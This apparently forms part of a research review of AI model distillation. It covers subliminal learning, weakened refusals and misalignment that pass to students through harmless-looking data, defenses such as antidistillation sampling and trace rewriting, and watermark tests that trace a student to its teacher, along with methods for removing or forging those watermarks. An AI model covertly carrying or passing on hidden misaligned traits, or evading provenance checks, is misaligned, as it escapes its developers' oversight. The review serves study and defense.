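GLM-5.2 is a useful comparison because Anthropic did not name its developer, Z.ai, in its accusation. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in CAISI's assessment, though much more often than the US models. The assessment does not cover whether Z.ai used distillation. These uneven safeguards could come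 from distillation, the developer's priorities or both, and testing the finished model cannot show which.

The test conditions also explain part of the gap. CAISI ran the US models with their external filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloads them could. Both setups are realistic, so the comparison supports the claim that dangerous abilities are available with weaker safeguards. But because only the US models had added filters, it provides little evidence about whether distillation is the cause.

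### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unwanted behavior can reach the student through data that looks harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), since published in *Nature*. They gave a teacher model standing instructions saying, for example, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher and never saw the instructions. After training, it named owls as its favorite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without those instructions. Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behavior could also pass to students through numbers, code or reasoning traces.

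The original work relied mainly on an OpenAI fine-tuning service that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it with open models, using 10,000 lists of numbers per trait. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller for Gemma and almost absent for Ministral-8B, and a few animals became less popular with Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers told to love them. A simple classifier could hardly tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5, which suggests that a developer inspecting the data would find little sign of the bias.

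Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In plain words, if the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's starting model, then a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least never away from it. A simplified version shows why. Let d be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let s be how strongly each parameter affects some output on the training prompts, such as the score of a particular number. The trait shifts that output by s · d. A student training to close this gap changes its own parameters by a small multiple of (s · d)s. To see how far this takes it in the teacher's direction, multiply by d:

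(s · d)s · d = (s · d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument holds only if s is the same for both models, which is why the shared starting point matters. It applies only to small steps and doesn't show how strong the trait will become.

### How far the effect extends

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that such transfer does occur, but is usually weak. They used small Pythia models and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students exceeded every control, and the median rise in preference was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their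 starting parameters and the order of their pre-training data, 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. Training on the teacher's token probabilities spread preferences more widely. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

There was also some doubt about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that it depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's parameters and training a small number of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt: one Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

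Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference without LoRA. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. Full training also transferred the preference when the dataset was much larger. Commercial datasets are often far larger than those in these experiments, so the 3% result offers limited reassurance.

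Filtering the content does not reliably keep traits from reaching the student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers passed on their preferences through faithful paraphrases of other text. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. The teacher and student in each pair shared a model. Traits have also passed between model families through answers to ordinary instructions, but Feng and colleagues report that those answers often contained faint traces of the trait that a careful reader could spot. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks hidden traits without harming performance on the task. The researchers tested it on datasets in which they had planted the traits themselves.

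### Weakened refusals and misalignment

A fondness for owls is harmless, so experiments on refusals are more relevant to safety. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered a teacher's internal activity so that it refused less, collected its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained a copy of the original model on them. They then measured what fraction of the damage reached the student:

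transfer ratio = (student's harmful compliance − control student's) / (altered teacher's harmful compliance − original teacher's)

For Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting, this was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The student complied with 60% of harmful requests even though its training data contained none. Llama-2-7B was more resistant. Its student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%, and with 25% when the teacher complied with 94%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

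Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, deliberately trained teachers to give bad advice. The misalignment passed to students through harmless prompts, more strongly when the students wrote their own responses and the teacher only scored them. Inspecting such a student's training text therefore can't rule out misalignment.

In both studies, the student started from the same model as the teacher or from the model that became the teacher. Hidden transfer is less likely when a company trains its own base model on a rival's answers. The risk is greatest for a developer that distills within its own model family, a use of distillation that nobody disputes. If one of its models has an unwanted trait, filtering that model's text may not keep the trait out of the next model.

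### Good conduct passes on too

The same mechanisms can work in the developer's favor. Askin and colleagues restored the student's good behavior by replacing the misaligned teacher with a well-behaved one. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples from almost any topic or kind of task also worked. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned from correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions. Those with a harm-avoiding teacher later chose safer options, while those with a harm-accepting teacher accepted risks to people. This suggests a careful teacher might make a rival's student somewhat more careful, even if the rival only wanted the teacher's solutions.

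A developer can also choose which part of a teacher's behavior to copy. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the students became safer without becoming overcautious.

Developers can also add safeguards after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues, the China Unicom researchers who tested DeepSeek's students, later fine-tuned all six and R1 itself on about 50,000 examples of safe behavior and reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 percentage points and harmful answers fell by 1.5, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. The dataset was a sixteenth the size of the one DeepSeek used to make the students, so a company that can afford large-scale distillation can probably afford this too. But if the company releases the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away, whether the model learned them from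 a teacher or from its developer.

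## Experiments on making outputs harder to learn from

A provider can't rely on its safeguards carrying over to a rival's "student", a model trained on its outputs, so it may try to keep its model's capabilities from carrying over instead. Besides hiding or summarizing reasoning traces, researchers have altered the text itself so that a customer can still use an answer but a student learns little from it. In early tests, some of these defenses badly damaged students with what looked like modest drawbacks for customers. In later tests, much of the damage disappeared when the distiller, meaning whoever trains on the outputs without permission, was a little more careful or trained the student further.

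### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks its next token. The method favors tokens that are plausible for the teacher but would make a student trained on them worse at a chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so the method uses a small open model, called the proxy, in its place.

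Imagine that the proxy takes one small training step on a candidate token. The step changes the proxy's parameters so that the token becomes more likely. It also raises or lowers the proxy's loss on the task, a number that is higher when the model does worse. For a small step,

change in loss ≈ η · (∇ℓ · ∇ log p(token))

Here η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and ∇ log p(token) is the direction that makes the token more likely. A positive result means that training on the token raises the loss.

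Working this out separately for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes one, would be far too slow. But the product in brackets also tells us how fast the token's log probability changes when the parameters move in the harmful direction. The provider can therefore make a slightly damaged copy of the proxy in advance, by adding ε · ∇ℓ to its parameters, and compare the two copies at each position:

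Δ(token) = [log p(token; damaged proxy) − log p(token; proxy)] / ε

The teacher then draws its next token with

p(token) ∝ exp(log p(token; teacher) / τ + λ · Δ(token))

where τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that λ · Δ is 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2 × e^1.5 = 0.90, so the more harmful token's probability rises from 20% to 53%.

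The teacher in the experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a small Qwen model and the student a small Llama model, so the defense had to work across model families. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while the student ended up worse than before training. Raising the teacher's temperature also makes the traces less useful for training, but doing as much harm to the student this way reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

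Even so, 70% is a large drop from the roughly 87% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems that the teacher solves without the defense. The traces also become harder to read. Savani and colleagues published one from a setting with 82% accuracy, in which the reasoning is clear apart from a few stray words. In another, from a setting with 71% accuracy, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", apologizes that it can't help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this pattern of degraded reasoning and a correct answer "anti-distillation hacking", and argues that the teacher's accuracy alone is not enough to judge a defense.

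### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher write normally and had a second model rewrite the finished trace. They wanted to satisfy two conditions:

accuracy(student trained on originals) − accuracy(student trained on rewrites) > δ

accuracy(teacher) − accuracy(teacher after rewriting) ≤ ε

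The loss to the student, δ, should be large, and the loss to the customer, ε, should be small. The rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the simplest version, the instruction stated only the purpose of the rewriting. In the best version, another model proposed many instructions. The researchers scored each instruction by training proxy students on the rewrites it produced and measuring how far the students' accuracy fell. The model then used these scores to propose better instructions. The researchers also tried changing individual tokens mathematically to hurt a proxy student, but this did less damage.

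With the optimized instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, up to 61 percentage points lower than students trained on the original traces. Stronger students lost more accuracy. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter was about 17 times as large as the teacher. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same gain in accuracy.

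*The Distillation Game* examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had released and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. About 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer, so in this dataset the optimized rewriting mostly deleted the reasoning. Consistent with this, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 8.6% after training on the rewrites, compared with 57.7% after training on the originals. The same model had scored 3.4% in the paper's earlier test of training on questions and answers alone.

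It would also explain why the researchers' own attempts to overcome the defense failed. They tried paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training and giving more weight to the informative steps, but neither can restore reasoning that is no longer there, and both made the students even worse.

*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also edits the reasoning once the answer is settled, but it proposes showing the original traces to authorized users and edited ones to everyone else. Honest customers would still see the original traces if the company can identify them.

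### Removing information from token probabilities

In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed distillation that uses the teacher's token probabilities. They tried to make those probabilities less informative without changing which token has the highest probability.

They measured the information with a quantity called conditional mutual information. Suppose you know only that the next word in a text is "bank". If you also learn that the model considered "shore" quite likely, you can guess that the text was about a river. If "lender" was likely instead, it was probably about money. Conditional mutual information is the average amount that the model's full list of scores tells you about the preceding text when you already know the correct next token:

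I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

X is the preceding text, Y is the correct next token, Z is the list of scores, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the scores contained no information beyond the correct token, the two uncertainties would be equal, the result would be zero, and a student would learn no more from the scores than from the token itself.

The defense multiplies the scores by a matrix M before the customer sees them, so that Z′ = M · Z. Processing the scores in this way can destroy information about the preceding text but can't create any, so the conditional mutual information never rises. That is a weak guarantee, because it also holds for a matrix that leaves the scores alone. The researchers therefore trained M to minimize

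loss = cross-entropy(Y, Z′) + λ · cos(g, g′)

The cross-entropy term keeps the correct token likely. The second term compares two changes to the parameters of a stand-in student model. The original scores would make the change g, and the altered scores would make the change g′. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. During training it fell to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102 degrees, so the altered scores pushed the student slightly away from where the original scores would have taken it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries. The researchers instead added the product of two narrow matrices to the identity matrix, which requires only about 9.6 million trainable entries.

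On 500 competition mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Under ordinary distillation, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 50.8% to 44.0%. The largest drop for any student was 12 points, on GSM8K. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, losses ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 points.

The defense protects less than these losses suggest. The same Qwen student scored 49.4% on the mathematics problems when it trained on correct solutions without a teacher. The teacher's unaltered probabilities had added only 1.4 points, so a distiller who noticed the problem could ignore the altered ones and lose very little. Fang and colleagues tested four distillation methods, but none was designed to get around the defense. The defense also applies only to APIs that still return token probabilities.

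### Nine defenses in one test

Studies of individual defenses are hard to compare because they use different models and data. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine versions of simpler defenses under the same conditions. They fall into three categories:

- Perturbation rewords an answer while trying to keep its meaning. A smaller model paraphrased the teacher's answers lightly, moderately or heavily.
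- Poisoning replaces some correct answers with plausible wrong ones.
- Throttling gives the customer less, either by removing the reasoning or by cutting off long answers.

The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang applied each defense to the same answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. Two ratios describe the outcome:

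distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defense / student's score without it

distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defense / teacher's score without it)

A provider wants both to be low. The table gives the students' percentage scores on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval+ (164 programming problems), and their scores on MT-Bench (conversation), which another model marks out of 10. The last two columns are averages over the three tests.

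| Defense | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Effectiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
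| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Most of the defenses made almost no difference. Many of the differences in score are small enough to be due to chance. On HumanEval+, for example, a score of 93.9% means only four more correct programs than a score of 91.5%. Heavy paraphrasing left the student slightly better at mathematics. Poisoning hurt customers more than distillers. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, but the student's fell by only 1.2 points.

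Removing the reasoning was the exception. It cut the student's mathematics score by more than half, but it also cut the teacher's score on the same test from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang treats the teacher's drop as the loss to customers from not having the reasoning. But the teacher had already worked out each problem before the defense removed anything, so its final answers should have been as accurate as before. The removal step may have damaged or lost many of them. If so, the test overstates the loss to customers, and perhaps also the harm to the student, which trained on the same damaged answers.

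The test also compares distilled students only with one another, not with the student before distillation. The student was already capable, and if it gained little from the teacher, a defense had little to prevent. The results are therefore better evidence that paraphrasing and occasional errors are weak defenses than that removing reasoning is a strong one.

### How the distiller's choices change the result

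Jiang's distiller asked each question once and trained on every response unaltered, and most studies of defenses assume the same. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little unless it specifies what the distiller can do, which they propose describing in three parts. The query budget is the number of requests the distiller can make. The data budget is the number of different prompts it has, which matters separately because good prompts are scarce. The interface profile lists what the API accepts, what the provider does to a response before returning it, and what the API returns, such as text alone or text with token probabilities.

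To show that these assumptions matter, they retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and the same 5,231 arithmetic problems. They considered only settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems.

They began with the original conditions of one request per problem and text-only responses. Basic cleaning of the collected text was enough to raise every student above its level before distillation. In the original evaluation, the stronger settings had left students below that level.

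They then raised the query budget. With two requests per problem, the students recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. An honest customer who gets more wrong answers will ask again, so Libon and colleagues suggest a "matched-utility budget", which allows the distiller as many requests as an honest customer would need to get correct answers. If every problem had a 70% chance of a correct answer on each try, a customer would need 1/0.7 = 1.43 tries on average, or about 7,470 requests for the whole set. A stronger defense makes more customers ask again, which justifies a larger budget for the distiller. At the stronger settings, this budget restored nearly all of the students' accuracy.

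The last change was to the interface. Some APIs let the customer write the opening of the model's response. Using this feature added about 5 points to the students' accuracy and, with larger query budgets, led to nearly full recovery at every setting. Anthropic has removed it from its recent models but DeepSeek still offers it, so the same defense could protect one company's model better than another's.

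*The Distillation Game* kept the number of requests fixed and changed how the student used the responses. One student trained on all the traces equally, and the other gave more weight to those that seemed most useful for learning. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student using traces equally | Student favoring useful traces | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
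| No defense | 87.2 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling cost the first student 23 points but the second only 5, about as much as it cost the teacher. It also nearly tripled the time needed to generate an answer. The product of experts is a cheaper defense that the same paper introduced. It mixes the teacher's predictions with those of a weaker proxy model:

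p(token) ∝ p(token; teacher)^(1−γ) · p(token; proxy)^γ

A larger γ gives the proxy more influence. The formula makes a token less likely when the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that such tokens contain what a student has not yet learned. A model graded the traces as easier to check than those from antidistillation sampling, and its grades largely agreed with human ratings of 30 traces. But the product of experts protected the teacher much less against the more selective student.

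Antidistillation sampling was also difficult to tune. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a smaller model from the same family and kept the strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. A provider would have to recalibrate the defense whenever it changed the proxy, or risk a similar drop in its own model's accuracy.

### Training after distillation

A company building a serious competitor is unlikely to rely on distillation alone. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that small models did best at mathematics when reinforcement learning followed distillation, as DeepSeek had expected. They then tested whether antidistillation sampling still worked after the reinforcement learning.

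The experiment tested three strengths of the defense, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings nearly caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces and did better than one that had skipped distillation, so the altered traces were still worth collecting. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also left the teacher hardly worth paying for.

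Javaheri and colleagues also tested the summaries that companies return in place of full reasoning traces. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on material derived from the summaries and answers of three commercial models. For two of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, they could compare this with training on the full traces, and students trained either way did about equally well after reinforcement learning. The researchers reported the findings to the companies before publishing. The experiments used only small students and mathematics problems, so they don't show how much a large laboratory could learn from summaries of a frontier model's work.

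A defense's success can also depend on the distillation method. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three defenses with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. With 1,000 queries, antidistillation sampling reduced what the student gained from a method that generates its own follow-up questions, but had little effect on plain fine-tuning. DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer to make its predictions harder to imitate, also had mixed effects. Trace rewriting reduced the student's performance more consistently, but only modestly. The student was larger than those in the original studies and saw fewer examples, so it may have depended less on the teacher.

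### Why useful answers are hard to protect

The failure of paraphrasing points to a basic limit. A reworded answer that is still correct and says the same thing contains what a student model needs. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a proof, where leaving out a step harms both a researcher who asks for the proof and a distiller who wants a model to learn to prove theorems. Computer code is similar because the finished program is both what the user wants and what the student learns from, which may be why none of Jiang's defenses lowered the student's programming score by more than 2.5 points.

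A reasoning trace is easier to protect than the final result because many customers want only the result. Someone who asks a model to repair a program usually doesn't need to see its failed attempts, but a student model may learn a great deal from them. Withholding the trace still makes the output less useful, especially to customers who need to check how the model reached its answer. A detailed summary helps those customers, but it also gives a distiller more material to train on.

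Providers can reduce this conflict by applying a defense only to suspicious users or sensitive subjects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a lightweight defense that changes the style of answers and that providers can turn on when needed. Javaheri and colleagues consider restrictions sensible in a narrow field such as cybersecurity, where the danger may justify the inconvenience. They also recommend looking for distillation across many related requests rather than in single ones.

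Distillers are hard to recognize from their requests, however. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two detectors picked out questions that a distillation method had generated from templates, but questions drawn from an ordinary collection looked much like normal traffic. Selective defenses require the provider to judge whether a customer is a distiller, just as closing an account does. If the provider is wrong, an honest customer may receive worse answers without knowing why.

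## Statistical tests that trace a model to its teacher

A provider that can't identify which customers are distilling its model may still be able to recognize the models they trained. Anyone can query a released model, and if its parameters are public, anyone can also see the probability it gives to each token. Some tests look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider placed in its own model's text. Others look for a resemblance to the teacher in style or probabilities. The better tests can show that a student learned from text a particular teacher wrote, but not how the student's developer got that text. The developer could have collected it from the public web, which now contains a lot of model output.

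### Watermarks that pass to the student

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the watermark design that most researchers build on. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list". It then slightly raises the score of every green token. Readers notice nothing because the list keeps changing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. In one example, a watermarked passage contains 28 green tokens, compared with about 9 if a person had written it.

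Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies worldwide. Anthropic introduced the marking to comply with European transparency rules, not to catch developers who train their models on Claude's outputs.

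*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a student can inherit a faint version of its teacher's watermark. The researchers had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. The student learned to prefer green tokens, the ones the watermark favors, only after word sequences like those in its training data, so checking its ordinary writing revealed little. The researchers therefore fed it new watermarked text from the teacher and counted how often its prediction for the next token was green.

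The test measures the strength of the evidence with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the student had learned nothing from marked text. When testers had access to the student's parameters, the p-value fell below 1 in 100,000 with only 5% of the training text marked. Through an API, the test needed about 10% marked text and roughly 10,000 queries.

### A worked example

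Suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at each position, and that 5,200 of 10,000 tokens from a suspect model turn out to be green. Chance alone would give 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the average, is

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / 50 = 4

A score this high occurs by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a more cautious upper bound on the p-value:

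p ≤ exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the observed green share and γ is the expected share. The bound is exp(−8), or about 3 in 10,000. Because the excess is only two percentage points, the result depends heavily on the number of tokens. A count of 520 green tokens out of 1,000 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent. If the 10,000 tokens were 2,500 distinct cases counted four times each, the standard deviation would be 100 and the z-score only 2, and a score at least that high occurs by chance about 2 times in 100. Removing repeats does not always solve the problem. When Sander and colleagues tested models through an API, they counted each sequence only once but at first included sequences that already appeared in the marked prompts. Models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value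 below 10⁻³⁰. After the researchers excluded those sequences, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected.

A properly calculated z-score of 4 is strong evidence that the suspect's word choices are connected to the provider's key. It doesn't mean there is a 99.997% probability that the developer distilled the provider's model, because the p-value doesn't account for how common distillation is or how the marked text reached the student. Sander and colleagues note that their method can identify training on a watermarked model's outputs but may not detect use of that model itself.

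### Removing and forging a watermark

Further training weakens an inherited watermark. After a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, the typical p-value in one of Sander and colleagues' experiments rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes two methods that deliberately and completely removed inherited watermarks. One paraphrases the training data to target the watermark, and the other reverses the watermark's effect each time the student generates text. The second method also preserved what the student had learned. A developer may therefore have trained on a watermarked model's outputs even if the test is negative.

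Some watermarks barely transfer to the student. When Sander and colleagues chose the green list using only the previous token, the student's average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴. When they used the previous four tokens, it was about 0.04, although the watermark was just as easy to detect in the teacher's own text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students need much more data to learn watermarks that distort the text less, the kind a commercial provider would prefer. The publication Every notes that Anthropic has not published its production settings, so outsiders can't tell whether a student would inherit Claude's mark. Android Authority reports that the mark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer wordings to choose from. It is probably also weaker in mathematics and code, which distillers often want.

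Attackers can also forge a watermark. *DITTO* (2025) trains a student model on watermarked text, extracts the inherited pattern and adds it to the output of an unrelated model. A company could then train on text that carries a provider's watermark but didn't come from the provider's model.

### Fingerprints made for distillation

Ordinary watermarks are meant to identify text, and only incidentally mark students. Xu and colleagues designed one that students would learn more easily, by adapting antidistillation sampling, the defense that uses a small proxy model to predict how a token will affect a student. Their version changes the teacher's score for each token in proportion to

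Δ(token) = q · (1 − L) if the token is green, or −q · L if it is not

where q is the probability that the proxy gives to the token and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. Suppose L is 0.5. A green token with a probability of 0.3 gets a boost of 0.15, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets almost none. An ordinary watermark would boost both equally, which wastes much of its effect on words that neither model is likely to use.

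The researchers trained 100 students on fingerprinted arithmetic solutions and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setup, with only API access to a student from a different model family than the proxy, the fingerprint identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones. An ordinary watermark identified 24%. However, the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results and set it to exclude every unmarked student. Zero false alarms in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The teacher solved only 67% of the problems with the fingerprint, while the same teacher solved about 89% without one in Ma and colleagues' experiments. That is a large loss of accuracy for a provider to accept on every answer.

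Ma and colleagues, who rewrote reasoning traces to make them less useful for training, also used rewriting to plant a secret association. They hid "x137 = 666" in 10% of the teacher's traces and later prompted suspect models with "x137 =". With 20 prompts, they identified each of their three students in at least 99% of trials, with a false alarm rate of no more than 2%. With five prompts, they identified one student in only 55% of trials. The rewriting didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy, and the association survived paraphrasing and the removal of words around every equals sign. But the researchers assumed the distiller didn't know what to look for, and a strange equation in one answer out of ten might stand out to anyone who searched the data for repeated phrases.

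Fingerprints can even pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still acquired a detectable fingerprint in the answer forms and solution strategies it chose.

### Tests without a watermark

Most model output in existing training sets has no known fingerprint, so investigators may have to rely on natural similarities between a student model and its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five open models and tried to match each student to its teacher. Comparing the overall similarity of their texts worked hardly better than chance. A classifier based on grammar patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun, a verb and an adverb, was 51% to 71% accurate across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing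 and 44% to 68% for a classifier based on word sequences. But the grammar classifier always names one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher is not among them, so it has no measured rate of false accusations.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

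score = loss of earlier version on the teacher's text − loss of suspect on the same text

A model's loss is lower on text it predicts better. Some text is easier to predict to begin with, so the suspect's loss has to be compared with the earlier version's. Suppose the earlier version's loss was 0.55 on teacher A's text and 0.95 on teacher B's, and the suspect's is 0.50 and 0.70. The suspect's loss is still lower on A's text, but it has fallen by only 0.05 there and by 0.25 on B's, so B is the more likely teacher.

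This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the researchers trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released students trained on R1's outputs. It was less reliable at deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher. This test confirmed the true teacher for 13 of the 19 students, including only one of the seven whose teacher was a Llama model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test never identified another candidate as the teacher if it had been calibrated on other students of the same teacher. Without that calibration, it did so in 5 of 19 cases.

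The method also depends on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero. A provider that hides its model's traces could run the test on its own copies of them, but a rival that bought only answers or summaries would not have trained on those traces.

If no earlier version is available, an investigator can train comparison models instead. In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained some comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02, though the study used only one teacher and one family of students.

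A model that gives a competitor's name as its own is a cruder kind of evidence, and it is weak because a model's account of its origins reflects sentences in its training data. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues planted the statement that the student's teacher was "Canada Goose", and students learned to repeat it. A sentence such as "I am ChatGPT" could come from a purchased answer or from a conversation that someone posted online, and a distiller can delete such sentences before training. The false-alarm rate would depend on how often models that never trained on purchased outputs also give a competitor's name.

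### How the error rates compare

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama student on 40,000 marked texts. Its figures in the table are based on individual texts, while most of the others are based on students or trials.

| Test | Correct detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited watermark (*WoE Wrote It?*) | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% of texts |
| Ordinary watermark (Xu and colleagues) | 24% of students | 0 of 100 |
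| Distillation fingerprint (Xu and colleagues) | 55% of students | 0 of 100 |
| Planted equation, 20 prompts (Ma and colleagues) | 99–100% of trials | 0–2% of trials |
| Grammar patterns (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Right teacher 51–71% of the time | Not measured |
| Earlier version as reference (Rawat and colleagues) | 13 of 19 students | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | 100% of students | 2%, set by the test |

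The false-alarm rates also measure different things. Ma and colleagues repeatedly prompted the same few undistilled models, which doesn't show how much results vary between undistilled models. Rawat and colleagues measured how often their test identified the wrong teacher, not how often it identified a teacher for a model that had none.

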